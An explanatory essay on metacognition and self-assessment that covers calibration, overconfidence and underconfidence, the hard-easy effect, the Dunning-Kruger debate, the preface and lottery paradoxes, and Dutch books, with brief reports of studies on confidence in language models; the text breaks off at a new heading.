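# How agents misjudge their own reasoning: overconfidence, denial of evidence and underconfidence

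## Beliefs about one's own beliefs

Metacognition is thinking about one's own thinking. It means judging how well one has understood, remembered or reasoned, and adjusting in response. It is useful to any agent that acts on its beliefs, whether a person, an organisation or an AI system, because some of those beliefs will be wrong and the agent won't automatically know which.

Agents can misjudge how reliable their own beliefs and reasoning are. Overconfidence means having more confidence in them than their reliability warrants, and underconfidence means having less. Motivated denial, a related failure, means rejecting or avoiding evidence because its conclusion is unwelcome rather than because the evidence is weak. Philosophers mostly ask what a rational agent ought to believe in such situations, while psychologists and economists more often ask people how sure they are of their answers and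 then check whether they were right.

### The doctor who has not slept

In *Higher-Order Evidence*, Christensen (2010) imagines a medical resident who diagnoses a patient and prescribes treatment. A nurse then points out that the resident has been awake for 36 hours. The resident knows how often tired people make mistakes, so she lowers her confidence until she has rechecked her thinking.

The doctor's belief that the patient has an embolism is a first-order belief, a belief about the world. Her belief that her diagnosis is probably sound is a second-order belief, a belief about her own beliefs or reasoning. She forms it through self-assessment, the process of judging how reliable or justified her conclusions are.

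The nurse's remark contains no information about the patient. Christensen explains why it still matters by distinguishing two ways a thinker is fallible. Her evidence may be limited, and she may make mistakes in handling it. A new weather forecast can make it right to expect less sun without implying that anyone reasoned badly yesterday. A forecaster who discovers that she tends to predict too much sun should also expect less, but because of a fault in her own forecasting. Philosophers call evidence about whether one's reasoning was sound higher-order evidence. Its relevance depends on whose reasoning it concerns. A rested colleague who had reached the same diagnosis from the same chart would have no reason to change her mind on learning how long the resident had been awake.

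It is less clear how much someone should doubt what she sees after being told that her coffee contained a hallucinogen. If the person who tells her is a known practical joker and is smirking, she may reasonably keep trusting her eyes.

A sleep-deprived doctor may well sense that she is doing worse than usual and still have little idea how well she has done. *Sleep Deprivation and Advice Taking* (2016) cites earlier studies in which sleepless people's confidence fell along with their performance. In *The Effect of Sleep Loss on Retrospective Metacognitive Judgements* (2025), sleep-deprived participants also rated their own performance lower than rested participants rated theirs. But on all five cognitive tests, people in both groups who scored above the median were about as likely to place themselves below it as above it.

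### Credence, coherence and calibration

A credence is a degree of belief, given as a probability between 0 and 1. If the doctor's credence in an embolism is 0.9, she is as sure of it as she would be of drawing a red ball from an urn with nine red balls and one white.

Credences are coherent when they obey the laws of probability. For example, if a doctor's credence that a patient has an embolism is 0.9, her credence that the patient doesn't have one must be 0.1. If it were 0.3, the two would add up to 1.2, but the laws require them to add up to 1.

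An agent with perfect knowledge of her own credences cannot coherently doubt her judgement on a question more than she doubts the answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy works through the algebra. Suppose her credence that the patient has an embolism is above 0.99, and she knows that it is. Suppose she also thinks there is more than a 5% chance that she is highly confident and wrong. She is certain that she is highly confident, so the whole of that 5% must come from the possibility that there is no embolism. Her credence in "no embolism" is then above 0.05 and her credence in an embolism is below 0.95, which contradicts the 0.99.

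Calibration is how closely an agent's credences match how often it is right. If a doctor has a credence of 0.9 in each of a hundred diagnoses and 90 are correct, she is calibrated at that level. If only 60 are correct, she is overconfident, and if 98 are, she is underconfident. She can be coherent in all three cases, because her credences of 0.9 that a diagnosis is correct and 0.1 that it is wrong add up to 1 however often she is right.

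The relation can be written as a curve. Let P(q) be her credence in a claim q, and PR an objective probability. Then

PR(q | P(q) = x) = y

gives the real chance y that q is true when she believes it to degree x, and perfect calibration is the line y = x. The curve also offers a way for self-doubt to be coherent after all. The doctor can hold q at 0.9, be 99% sure that she does, and think it at least as likely as not that claims she holds at 0.9 in this state have a real chance of only 0.6. No contradiction follows, because her credence and her reliability are now different quantities and she is not completely certain about them. She still has to decide what to do about the gap.

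An agent can be calibrated without reasoning well. In an example from the same encyclopedia entry, Anton and Ana draw opposite conclusions from the same evidence, and only Anton reads it correctly. Both then learn that people in their condition are right 60% of the time. Under a rule that sets credence equal to expected reliability, each should be 0.6 confident in their own conclusion, even though Anton reasoned better. Under an amended rule, both should be 0.6 confident in whichever conclusion the evidence favours. This seems fairer, but Ana cannot follow it because she is wrong about which conclusion the evidence favours.

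A doctor who is 0.7 sure of every diagnosis and right about 70% of them is perfectly calibrated, but her confidence doesn't help her pick out the cases to recheck. She lacks discrimination, the degree to which an agent's confidence separates its correct answers from its wrong ones. Fleming (2023), in *Metacognition and Confidence*, calls this metacognitive sensitivity and treats it separately from bias, a general tendency to report too much or too little confidence.

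### Monitoring and control

Nelson and Narens (1990), in *Metamemory*, built a theory of learning and remembering around the difference between judging one's reasoning and acting on that judgment. They divide cognition into an object level, where remembering or reasoning happens, and a meta-level, which contains a model of the object level. Information flows up to the meta-level through monitoring and back down through control, which can start, continue, change or stop a piece of thinking. They compare monitoring to listening through a telephone handset and control to speaking into it.

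Monitoring a system and controlling it can each occur without the other. Nelson and Narens describe a "spylike" mechanism that has information about a system but no influence on it. A doctor is in a similar position if she agrees that she is too tired to be trusted but still sends off a prescription unchecked.

Even when control works as it should, it can do harm if the monitoring behind it is poor. In an experiment that Nelson and Narens report, students had to study each item until they were sure they would recall all of them on a coming test. They recalled 49%. This suggests that they misjudged what they had learned and stopped too soon, though some may have got bored, and Nelson and Narens wanted more work on motivation. The students also had only one study session for each item, whereas people outside the laboratory can return to the material and often master it.

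In *Neural Mechanisms Underlying Metacognitive Processes in Sequential Decision-Making*, Nanjo and Aguilar-Lleyda (2026) asked 34 volunteers to judge which of two circles was larger, rate their confidence, and then judge the same pair again. People tended to keep wrong first answers they had been confident in, while low confidence helped them correct their mistakes. Brain scans linked confidence in the first answer mainly to one region of the medial prefrontal cortex, and changes of mind to another region nearby. This fits the idea that judging one's confidence and revising one's answer are connected but separable processes.

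Ji, Grossmann and Karimi (2026), in *Metacognition Should Be the Scientific Framework for Bounded and Effective Self-Governance*, apply the distinction to generative AI. They use "metacognition" for a function, without implying conscious introspection, and count monitoring as metacognitive only if the system can use the result to evaluate or control what it does. A confidence score that a model outputs but nothing uses would therefore not count.

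### From evidence to action

The doctor starts from evidence, such as symptoms and lab tests, and forms a belief with some credence. She then assesses that belief and, depending on the assessment, keeps her credence, lowers it or goes back for more evidence. Finally, she acts on her resulting credence by prescribing or ordering another test.

Overconfidence is an error in how an agent assesses its own reasoning. For example, when a nurse points out that a doctor hasn't slept, the doctor replies that she has always worked well without sleep. She keeps her credence at 0.9, although her record when sleep-deprived would support only 0.6.

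Motivated denial happens earlier, as a person goes from evidence to belief. A doctor who has already told a family that the patient has an embolism might, for that reason, blame the machine when a scan shows none, or avoid ordering the scan. Dismissing the result would be sensible if she had good reason to think the machine was broken, so whether this is denial depends on her reason for doing it.

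An agent can also trust a sound belief too little, even after checking it. A doctor might sleep, recheck the chart and get a colleague's agreement, yet still have only 0.6 confidence in a diagnosis that deserves 0.9. She could also trust the diagnosis fully and judge that treatment should start at once, but not start it. Philosophers call this practical akrasia, which means acting against one's own judgement of what it is best to do. In that case her confidence is appropriate, but she fails to act on her judgement.

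*Confidence and Certainty in Medical Diagnoses within Acute Healthcare*, by Aiyer, Higham and Yeung, reviewed 77 studies, 33 of which analysed calibration. It found little sign that clinicians' confidence matched their accuracy, with overconfidence in some studies and underconfidence in others. Confidence was related to testing, prescribing and referral, but not in a simple way, since studies have linked unnecessary medication to both too much confidence and too little. Most of the 77 studies used written case descriptions, which have a known right answer but may be a poor guide to how clinicians behave on a ward.

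### When the error protects itself

A false belief about the quality of one's own reasoning tends to be harder to correct than an ordinary false belief. A doctor who wrongly thinks there is a free bed upstairs will find out when she rings the ward. If she wrongly thinks her reasoning is sound, she is less likely to find out, because she rechecks, asks a colleague or orders another test only if she thinks she might have missed something. Socrates held that admitting his ignorance allowed him to learn, because he would have had no motive to look for answers if he had been sure he already knew them. Fleming gives the example of a student who thinks he knows a topic better than he does, so he stops studying and goes out with friends.

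Repeating the same reasoning may not help either. Suppose the doctor argues that the patient has an embolism, that she diagnosed an embolism, and that her lack of sleep therefore did not impair her judgment. Christensen regards this argument as begging the question, even when the original conclusion is true, because it relies on the reasoning that is in doubt.

The doctor needs some independent information, which the nurse provides. It need not be very good. *Confirmation bias is adaptive when coupled with efficient metacognition* (2021) reports simulations of agents that give more weight to evidence for what they already believe. These agents became more open to new information if they could recognise their own mistakes and assign them low confidence. The self-monitoring part did not have to be more reliable than the decision-making part, but it had to draw on partly separate information.

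*The Dark Side of Moral Conviction* (2025) describes an experiment in which French participants judged whether news headlines were true and could pay a small fee for information that would confirm or debunk them. Participants wanted the information more when they felt less sure, even though their confidence was only weakly related to their accuracy. As a result, the people who most needed a correction were not reliably the ones who sought the information.

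In 2024, *Information search under uncertainty across transdiagnostic psychopathology and healthy ageing* noted that little research had directly tested how distorted confidence changes the search for information. Hong, Son and Kim (2026) came closer to such a test in *Metacognition and diagnostic decision-making*. In the first of their two experiments, 86 students diagnosed invented patients whose symptoms appeared in three stages. Some students had studied a sheet of diseases for five minutes beforehand, some kept the sheet throughout, and some never saw one. Overall, brief exposure to medical knowledge was associated with overconfidence and with seeking less further information. The participants were undergraduates, not clinicians, and the researchers registered their hypotheses only after collecting the data, so the result is merely suggestive.

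Underconfidence, like overconfidence, makes it harder for an agent to correct its mistakes. An agent that distrusts all its conclusions will keep searching after the search has stopped being useful, and it has no good way to tell which answers need more work.

An agent's misjudgments can vary from one question to the next, because the evidence and the stakes differ. The same doctor might be too sure about a rare condition she has only read about, too hesitant about a routine one, and unwilling to accept the evidence when she has made a promise to the patient's family. *Impact of performance and information feedback on medical interns' confidence–accuracy calibration* (2023) shows that interns' calibration varied with the difficulty of the case. They diagnosed 65% of easy cases correctly and 40% of difficult ones, but their average confidence rating fell only from 6.34 to 5.41. Confidence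 was weakly related to accuracy on the easy cases and hardly related at all on the difficult ones.

The same language model can also be too stubborn about its own choices and too easily moved by criticism. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) tested Gemma 3, GPT-4o and o1-preview, measuring each model's confidence without leaving it any memory of its first answer. The models became more confident in an answer because they had chosen it, and were reluctant to change it. They also gave far more weight to advice that contradicted them than to advice that agreed, in a way that departed from Bayesian updating, the standard rule for revising credences on new evidence.

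## Confidence that exceeds accuracy

The study of medical interns' calibration found that they were much less accurate on difficult cases than on easy ones but only slightly less confident. Psychologists have found the same pattern in many other tasks and usually call it overconfidence. In *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, Moore and Healy (2008) argue that researchers have used this word for three different errors, and that a person can make one while making the reverse of another.

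### Overestimation, overplacement and overprecision

Overestimation means thinking one's performance was better than it was. A student who believes she got five questions right on a quiz, when she got three, has overestimated her score. Overplacement means overrating one's performance relative to other people's, as when a student expects to come top of the class and half the class beats her. Overprecision means being too certain that one's belief is accurate. Researchers usually test for it by asking people for a range that they are 90% sure contains some quantity, such as the length of the Nile. In studies that Moore and Healy cite, these ranges contain the right answer less than half the time.

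Suppose everyone in a class gets one question right on a very hard quiz. One student thinks she got two right and everyone else got three. She has overestimated her score but underplaced herself, because she did as well as the others. If she is also 95% sure that she got exactly two right, she is overprecise.

Many experiments cannot separate overestimation from overprecision, because participants answer a single question and say how likely they are to be right. Someone who is too sure that absinthe is a liqueur overestimates her performance on that question and is too certain of her belief, and these are the same mistake. Researchers can tell the two apart by asking people to estimate their score on a set of questions.

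### The quiz experiment

Moore and Healy gave 82 people 18 ten-question trivia quizzes, with an easy, a medium and a hard quiz on each of six topics. Before and after each quiz, participants gave a probability for each possible score from 0 to 10, both for themselves and for a randomly chosen earlier participant. They earned money for doing well and, under a quadratic rule related to the Brier score, for reporting their probabilities honestly.

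| Quiz | Average score | Average guess at own score | Overestimation | Overplacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 8.86 | 8.64 | −0.22 | 0.48 |
| Medium | 5.92 | 5.93 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Hard | 0.71 | 1.50 | 0.79 | −1.36 |

The last column shows overplacement, which is how far participants thought they had beaten the other person minus how far they really had. On hard quizzes they overestimated their scores and underplaced themselves, and on easy quizzes they did the opposite. Across the 18 quizzes, overestimation and overplacement had a correlation of −0.64. Participants saw the right answers and both scores after every round, but their estimates of their own scores didn't steadily improve.

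Overprecision, by contrast, appeared at every level of difficulty. From each set of probabilities a participant gave, the researchers found the range of scores whose total probability was closest to 90%. On average, participants gave these ranges a 90.5% chance of containing the real score, but the ranges contained it only 73.1% of the time. They did so 55.1% of the time for estimates made before the quiz, when participants knew little about it, and 85.6% of the time for those made just afterwards. Participants still had some sense of their uncertainty, since those whose guesses were furthest off tended to give wider ranges.

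### The hard-easy effect

People tend to overestimate their performance on hard tasks and underestimate it on easy ones, a pattern called the hard-easy effect. Moore and Healy explain that after a quiz, people have imperfect information about how they did and worse information about how others did. Sensible guesses about both will therefore stay close to what people expected beforehand, and guesses about others will stay closer. This explanation doesn't assume that people are vain.

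Suppose people expect to score 5 out of 10 on a quiz that turns out to be easy, and everyone scores 8. Each person feels that she scored about 8 but knows that such feelings are unreliable, so she averages the 8 with the 5 she expected and guesses 6.5. She knows less about how the others did, so she adjusts her estimate for them by half as much and guesses 5.75. She has underestimated her own score by 1.5 points, yet she thinks she beat the others by 0.75. If everyone scores 2 instead, she guesses 3.5 for herself and 4.25 for the others, so she overestimates her score and thinks she did worse than average.

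The model behind this treats a person's score as S + L, where S is how easy the quiz is for everyone and L is her own skill or luck. Her feeling about her score is y = S + L + E, where E is random error. Before the quiz, she expects an average score of m, and she expects L and E to be zero on average. If the three quantities are independent and normally distributed, with variances vS, vL and vE, Bayes' rule gives:

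own score: a·m + (1 − a)·y, where a = vE / (vS + vL + vE)

another person's score: b·m + (1 − b)·y, where b = (vL + vE) / (vS + vL + vE)

The weight on her earlier expectation is larger for the other person because her own skill or luck tells her nothing about his. With variances of 1, 1 and 2, a is 1/2 and b is 3/4, which gives exactly the guesses of 6.5 and 5.75 above. (The published article prints b's formula as the weight for one's own score. That must be a slip, because someone who knew her score exactly would then still guess closer to 5.)

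The data fit this account reasonably well. Before the quiz, participants expected an average score of 5.36 for themselves and for the other person. In a statistical model of their guesses after the quiz, this expectation had a weight of 0.08 for their own score and 0.28 for the other person's. The same reasoning may explain some odd findings outside the laboratory. For example, smokers overestimate their chance of getting lung cancer but believe they are at less risk than other smokers. New drivers think they are worse than average, and experienced drivers think they are better.

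Moore and Healy do not claim that people calculate like this. They need only assume that a person's new estimate falls between her old one and the new evidence. They also say that their theory explains little about when people will be overprecise.

### Does miscalibration show irrationality?

If sensible reasoning can make people overestimate their scores on hard quizzes, a gap between confidence and accuracy doesn't prove that anyone reasoned badly. Dorst (2023), in *Being Rational and Being Wrong*, develops this into a general objection to the way researchers interpret calibration studies. He calls people "over-calibrated" if their confidence exceeds their accuracy, and keeps the word "overconfident" for those who are more confident than is rational given their evidence. The usual argument from one to the other goes like this:

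1. Of the claims that people are 80% confident in, only 60% are true.
2. If it were rational to be 80% confident in those claims, about 80% of them would be true.
3. So it was rational to be less than 80% confident in them.
4. People who are more confident than is rational are, to that extent, irrational.
5. So these people are irrational.

Dorst objects to premise 2. A student whose geography teacher gave her an outdated textbook will be confident and often wrong, but she is misinformed rather than irrational. Or suppose an urn contains 60 coins with two heads and 40 with two tails, and someone is about to draw one coin and toss it ten times. It is rational to be 60% confident that any given toss will land heads. But either all ten will land heads or none will, so a rational person is certain to be miscalibrated.

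He still thinks premise 2 is often reasonable, and he gives two conditions for it. Deference means that the researcher has no information that would make her trust the rational opinion less. If she learned that it was rational for a test-taker to be 80% confident in each answer in a set, she should be 80% confident in each of them too. Independence means that once she knows what confidence was rational, learning that some answers were wrong should not change her view of the rest.

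When both hold, calibration is good evidence about rationality. In one of Dorst's examples, a test-taker is 80% confident in each of 50 answers, and a researcher initially thinks the rational average confidence is equally likely to be any whole percentage from 60% to 99%. If 70% of the answers are correct, the researcher's credence that the rational average was below 75% should rise from 37.5% to 78%.

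But by scoring the test, the researcher also learns how many answers were right overall, which the test-taker did not know when he stated his confidence. If every answer was wrong, none of the answers he was 80% confident in were true, however rational he was. A lower-than-expected score has a similar but weaker effect. Dorst argues that the overall score is weak evidence of whether someone was overconfident, because it depends on which answers he chose and not on how sure he was of them. In a variant of the example, information of this kind lowers the accuracy the researcher should expect from a rational person by ten percentage points. Finding that 70% of the answers were true should then reduce her credence that the rational average was below 75%, from 37.5% to 22%.

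To see how large the effect might be, he simulated a forecaster who knows the exact bias of every coin. Her average confidence was 72.7% in runs where she got 60% of her predictions right, 75% where she got 75% right, and 77% where she got 90% right. She therefore showed a hard-easy effect even though her judgement was perfect.

Dorst then asked 200 US residents which of two American cities had more people, using pairs drawn from the 20 largest cities. On average they were 79.8% confident and 68.0% accurate. On the hard pairs, which fewer than 75% of people got right, they were 75.1% confident and 45.2% accurate, worse than chance. On the easy pairs they were 84.7% confident and 92.1% accurate.

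The participants did much worse than a simulation of perfectly rational people, though the gap was smaller than their gap from perfect calibration. A simulation in which people's confidence varied randomly around the rational level came close to the real results. However, only 183 of its 8 million runs had an accuracy of 51.5% or less, and the participants' accuracy on hard pairs was even lower. Dorst thinks this is because Independence fails here, since a person whose knowledge of cities is misleading on one pair is likely to be misled on others. A model that allowed for this fitted well, but he only thought of applying it after seeing the data.

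Dorst's objection to premise 2 is convincing, but the evidence that these participants were roughly rational is much weaker. The first well-fitting model needed random errors with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, which is very large on a scale that runs from 50% to 100%. Dorst himself presents the study as a demonstration of the method, not a proper test of the hard-easy effect.

### Replies, and the effect of paying for accuracy

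The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer had earlier defended human judgement on similar grounds. Kahneman and Tversky replied in 1996 that people's probability judgements should be calibrated, whatever a rational person would have said. But the urn example makes this hard to accept as a standard for every set of judgements, because nobody could meet it in that case without knowing which coin was drawn.

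Other critics found that random errors in how people report their confidence could not explain the miscalibration in their data. Dorst answers that his model concerns a different kind of error, the difference between the confidence people report and the confidence that would be rational. He also accepts that Deference can be disputed, because two people might rationally reach different credences from the same evidence. The researcher then need not defer to what is rational for the test-taker. But if Deference fails for that reason, the usual argument for irrationality loses its support too.

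Overprecision appears on both easy and hard tasks, which may make it better evidence of irrationality, though Dorst is not sure that it does. Being 90% sure that the Amazon is between 1,000 and 5,000 miles long amounts to being 95% sure that it is at least 1,000 and 95% sure that it is at most 5,000. If only about three-quarters of such 95% claims are true on a hard test, the ranges will miss the correct answer about half the time.

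People may also not give the range they were asked for. A dinner guest who is asked when she will arrive says "about half past five" because "between five and eight" would be useless, and she may answer a researcher the same way. But that would be a poor excuse if she understood the request and stood to gain from being calibrated. In an online discussion, Dorst replied that most of these studies do not give people a proper incentive to report their true ranges. Such an incentive is hard to design: people who are paid whenever their range contains the answer should give enormous ranges, and people who are paid for being right nine times out of ten can give nine enormous ranges and one that is obviously wrong.

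Moore and Healy avoided most of this problem by never asking participants to name a range and by paying them so that honest probabilities earned the most on average. The participants were still overprecise, though less so than people in most earlier studies.

Paying people for accurate confidence often makes them more confident without making them more accurate. In *Reducing cheap talk?*, Bröder, Navarro-Báez and Undorf (2025) asked people to study a list of words and predict how likely they were to recall each one. Everyone earned money for the words they recalled, and one group could also gain or lose up to five cents on each prediction. In two experiments, with 128 and 129 participants, the extra payment raised predictions overall without affecting recall, which produced substantial overconfidence. In the first experiment, but not the second, people also became slightly better at telling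 which words they would remember.

The payment rule may be part of the cause. It rewarded extreme predictions, so someone who was 70% sure of recalling a word would earn the most on average by saying 100%. But it would also reward someone who was 30% sure for saying 0%, so it does not explain why predictions rose in general.

Bröder and colleagues also review earlier work, most of it with similar results. When Meloy and colleagues paid people for accurate 90% ranges, the ranges became narrower and contained the right answer less often. This is some evidence against the idea that people give narrow ranges only because they have no incentive to give wider ones. Lebreton and colleagues found that people became more confident when they could win money for accurate confidence judgements, and somewhat less overconfident when they could lose money for inaccurate ones. In two studies of real exams,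 payment reduced overconfidence only because the students did better in the exams.

### The Dunning-Kruger effect

Kruger and Dunning (1999), in *Unskilled and Unaware of It*, tested students on humour, grammar and logic. Those in the bottom quarter scored at the 12th percentile on average but put themselves at the 62nd. The best performers tended to underestimate their standing. Kruger and Dunning proposed that people who lack a skill also lack the knowledge to notice their mistakes. Someone who doesn't know the rules of grammar, for example, cannot see which of her sentences break them. They also found that training people in the skill helped them recognise how limited their ability had been.

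Critics point out that much of this pattern would appear even if skilled and unskilled people were equally bad at judging themselves. Suppose people place themselves at the 65th percentile on average, and a ten-point rise in someone's actual percentile raises their guess by only two points. People in the bottom quarter, at about the 12th percentile on average, will guess about the 57th, and people in the top quarter, at about the 87th, will guess about the 72nd. The bottom group overestimates itself by 45 points and the top group underestimates itself by 15, even though both groups' guesses follow the same rule. Luck adds to the effect, because some of the lowest scorers did worse on the test than they usually would.

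If the task is so hard that people place themselves at the 35th percentile on average, the same rule makes the top group wrong by 45 points and the bottom group by only 15. Burson, Larrick and Klayman (2006) found such a pattern on their harder tasks, where the best performers judged their standing less accurately than the worst performers. This is hard to explain if poor self-knowledge is mainly a problem of the unskilled.

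Dorst adds that rational people should also overestimate themselves more as a test gets harder for them. McIntosh and Della Sala, psychologists at the University of Edinburgh, call the popular version of the effect a "reductive meme" and want more careful studies of how people estimate their own abilities.

Kruger and Dunning's explanation could still be right. Testing it requires checking whether unskilled people are worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths (2021) did this in large replications and concluded that they were. The effect therefore seems partly real, but the gap between the 12th percentile and the 62nd is a bad measure of its size.

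*MedQ-Deg* (2026) applied the idea to AI by testing models that take both images and text on medical images of decreasing quality. As the images got worse, the models' accuracy fell substantially but their confidence remained high, which the study calls the "AI Dunning-Kruger Effect". On the most degraded images, the weaker models tended to be more overconfident. Confidence that barely responds to a bad image is a serious problem. The comparison between weak and strong models is less informative, because the study measures overconfidence as the gap between confidence and accuracy. If two models are equally confident, the less accurate one will always have the larger gap.

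### Confidence in one's own reasoning

Most of these experiments measure how sure people are of a fact or a score. In *On Prior Confidence and Belief Updating*, Chan, Charness and colleagues (2025) instead asked people how sure they were that they had drawn the right conclusion from evidence.

They showed 118 people, mostly students, grids of 100 black and white squares, in which each white square stood for a successful project. A computer would pick one square at random, and participants estimated the probability that it was white. They then learned the result of a test that was right either 60% or 80% of the time, and gave a new probability. For example, if 70 squares are white and an 80% reliable test indicates success, Bayes' rule gives

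(0.7 × 0.8) / (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2) ≈ 0.90.

Participants could earn $3 if their answer was within three percentage points of the correct one. To measure their confidence, the researchers let them swap this bet for a lottery with a known chance of winning $3. Someone who is 70% sure that her answer is close enough should swap only if the lottery offers more than a 70% chance.

In one condition, participants could look at the grid for up to 30 seconds, long enough to count the squares. Their confidence in their first probability exceeded their accuracy by only three points, but their confidence in their updated probability exceeded their accuracy by 73 points. When they saw the grid for only a quarter of a second, the gaps were 37 points for the first probability and 51 for the updated one.

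The 73-point gap is the clearest evidence of overconfidence in reasoning, because these participants knew roughly how many squares were white. They mainly had trouble combining that number with the test result, and about a third of them never changed their probability in response to the test. People who were more confident in their first answer also tended to be more confident in their second. Chan and colleagues take this as a sign that most participants wrongly believed they were updating correctly.

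Dorst's objection applies here only in part. The participants received no feedback showing that their method was wrong, and some overconfidence is expected on a task this hard. But his perfect forecaster was only about 13 points too confident when she got 60% of her predictions right. Misleading evidence doesn't explain the overconfidence well either, because participants who had counted the squares had all the numbers they needed. Getting within three points of the answer Bayes' rule gives was demanding, but participants who found it difficult could have reported low confidence, which would have earned them more on average. However, some people may prefer betting on themselves to playing a lottery, which would make them look more confident than they were.

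Better information thus made people's first answers more accurate while making them *more* overconfident about what followed from those answers.

*Metacognition in LLMs* (2026), a survey of research on how language models assess their own reasoning, reports that prompting models to reflect on their reasoning can improve their performance on reasoning tasks and help them express their uncertainty more faithfully. It remains unclear whether, and to what extent, models are capable of genuine metacognition.

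*The Source of Competence Shapes Metacognition in Language Models*, a study from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, found that a model's confidence often doesn't drop in line with its ability. The researchers weakened models in several ways, such as using smaller versions, cutting their reasoning short, partly degrading what they had memorised, and storing their internal numbers less precisely. They found narrow bands in which a model had lost much of its ability but remained highly confident. Models with similar accuracy could also differ greatly in how overconfident they were. Models were much more overconfident when they relied on partial or outdated memory than when they knew nothing relevant or answered from evidence supplied to them. A low score on a topic is therefore not enough to predict whether a model will be overconfident about it.

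Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, found that the confidence of 20 leading models depends on how difficult a question is for models in general, not on how good each model is at answering it compared with the others. A system that sends each question to whichever model reports the most confidence may therefore choose one that is no more likely than the others to get it right. Moore and Healy's human participants, by contrast, knew more about their own scores than about other people's.

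## Confidence in beliefs that contradict one another

Researchers usually need to know the right answers to tell whether someone is overconfident. But when a person's beliefs contradict one another, researchers can tell that at least one is false without knowing the right answers. For example, a doctor might believe that she has examined everyone on her ward, that Mr Hall is on her ward, and that she has never examined Mr Hall.

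### Being inconsistent, knowing it and ruling it out

The doctor may hold these beliefs without considering them together. Whether she is overconfident then depends on how sure she is of them. At most two of the three are true, so if she is 90% confident in each, her confidence exceeds her accuracy by at least 23 percentage points. In general, at most n − 1 of n inconsistent beliefs are true, so anyone whose average confidence in them is above 1 − 1/n is overconfident. That limit is 67% for three beliefs but 99% for a hundred, so someone can be very sure of each belief in a large inconsistent set without being overconfident.

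If a colleague points out the conflict, the doctor knows that her beliefs are inconsistent. Her view of them is then accurate rather than overconfident, though she may not know which belief to give up.

Someone who is sure that her beliefs are consistent is making a claim about her own reasoning, and that claim needs support. The doctor would be overconfident if she made it without checking, even if her beliefs happened to be consistent. Checking also takes more than comparing her beliefs about Mr Hall in pairs, since any two of them could be true together. A person with thousands of beliefs who is certain that they are all consistent is almost always overconfident.

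### The preface paradox

*The Paradox of the Preface* (Makinson, 1965) describes an author who knows her beliefs are inconsistent and still seems reasonable. She believes every statement in her new book. But readers found mistakes in her earlier books, so she also believes that this one contains some, and she says so in the preface. Makinson quotes a real preface of this kind, the mathematician Raymond Wilder's from 1952. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Paradoxes*, the 1982 reprint of Wilder's book has three pages of corrections.

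Suppose the book makes 100 independent claims and the author has a credence of 0.99 in each. The chance that all of them are true is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 0.37. She should therefore be about 63% confident that the book contains a mistake, although she would bet heavily on any one claim. These credences are coherent. The figure of 0.37 depends on the claims being independent. It would be 0.99 if the claims were all true or all false together, and zero if exactly one was bound to be false.

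In 1961 the philosopher Henry Kyburg used a lottery with 100 tickets and one winner to show how plausible rules for rational belief can lead to a contradiction. Suppose it is rational to believe anything with a probability of at least 0.99. Then it is rational to believe that any given ticket will lose. Suppose also that anyone who rationally believes two things may rationally believe both together. Applying this conjunction rule repeatedly leads to the belief that every ticket will lose, which contradicts the belief that one will win. Kyburg gave up the conjunction rule. He held that a rational person can have beliefs that cannot all be true, but can never believe a single statement that contradicts itself.

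Makinson himself answered in 1965 that each of the author's beliefs is rational but the whole set is not. He admitted the "perhaps unwelcome" implication that she must change her beliefs to have a rational set. It is hard to see how she could, since she doesn't know which claim is wrong. If she instead withdrew the admission in the preface and believed that the book was free of mistakes, she would resemble the philosopher who says that all his present views are correct, whom Makinson calls "rash and over-confident".

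Giving up the conjunction rule has a cost too, because philosophers rely on inconsistency when they argue. For example, the following four claims are each plausible but cannot all be true:

- Only another justified belief can justify a belief.
- Chains of justification never go in a circle.
- Every chain of justification is finite.
- Some beliefs are justified.

Most philosophers take the conflict as a reason to reject one of the four claims. If inconsistent beliefs are acceptable, it is unclear why they should reject any. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that Kyburg might reply that inconsistency matters more in a small set, and the laws of probability support this reply. A coherent person's average credence in these four claims cannot exceed 0.75, so at least one of them deserves real doubt. For the author's 101 beliefs, including the one in the preface, the average credence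 can be as high as 0.99.

In a harder case, a logic student has to pick 100 truths from a list of statements, each of which is either a tautology, which is true because of its logical form alone, or a contradiction. He believes each of his answers but modestly thinks that at least one is wrong. If one is wrong, he believes a contradiction. If none is, he still believes one, because "at least one of these is false" is then itself a contradiction. Kyburg's view would therefore rule out the student's modesty, although it seems as sensible as the author's.

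In later work, Makinson accepted that inconsistent beliefs can be rational. Makinson (2012), in *Logical questions behind the lottery and preface paradoxes*, seeks criteria for when someone may keep such beliefs, and treats conjunction as a "lossy" rule. Joining two independent claims, each held with 0.99 confidence, gives a claim that deserves 0.98 confidence, and joining ten gives one that deserves 0.90. This seems the best way to treat the rule, because applying it a few times does little harm, but an author who applied it 100 times would believe something that is probably false.

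### Dutch books

Incoherent credences can lead an agent to accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money, which philosophers call a Dutch book. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.7 that it will rain tomorrow and 0.5 that it won't. She will think £0.70 a fair price for a bet that pays £1 if it rains, and £0.50 a fair price for a bet that pays £1 if it doesn't. If she buys both, she pays £1.20. Exactly one of them will pay out, so she gets £1 back and loses £0.20 whether or not it rains.

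If her credences were 0.4 and 0.5 instead, a bookmaker could buy the same two bets from her for £0.90. She would then pay out £1, losing £0.10. She is safe from both tricks only if her credences add up to 1.

A Dutch book argument shows that an agent with incoherent beliefs will regard a set of bets as fair even though they are logically guaranteed to lose her money. She may never lose any, because she might not be offered the bets or might refuse them. The guaranteed loss matters mainly as a sign that her opinions conflict. For example, suppose she values two bets at £1.20 in total, where one pays £1 if a claim is true and the other pays £1 if it is false. Exactly one of them will pay out, so together they are worth £1.

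The Dutch book argument also does not show which credence an incoherent agent should change, or that coherent credences are accurate, since a coherent agent can still be badly calibrated. The writer in the preface paradox is safe from a Dutch book if her credence that the whole book is correct is 0.37.

Incoherent credences can guarantee overconfidence. Suppose an agent has credence 0.7 in "rain" and 0.5 in "no rain". Exactly one of the two is true, so her accuracy is 50%, but her average confidence is 60%. If her credences were 0.4 and 0.5, her average confidence would be 45%, and she would be underconfident.

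### Moore's paradox and the anti-expert

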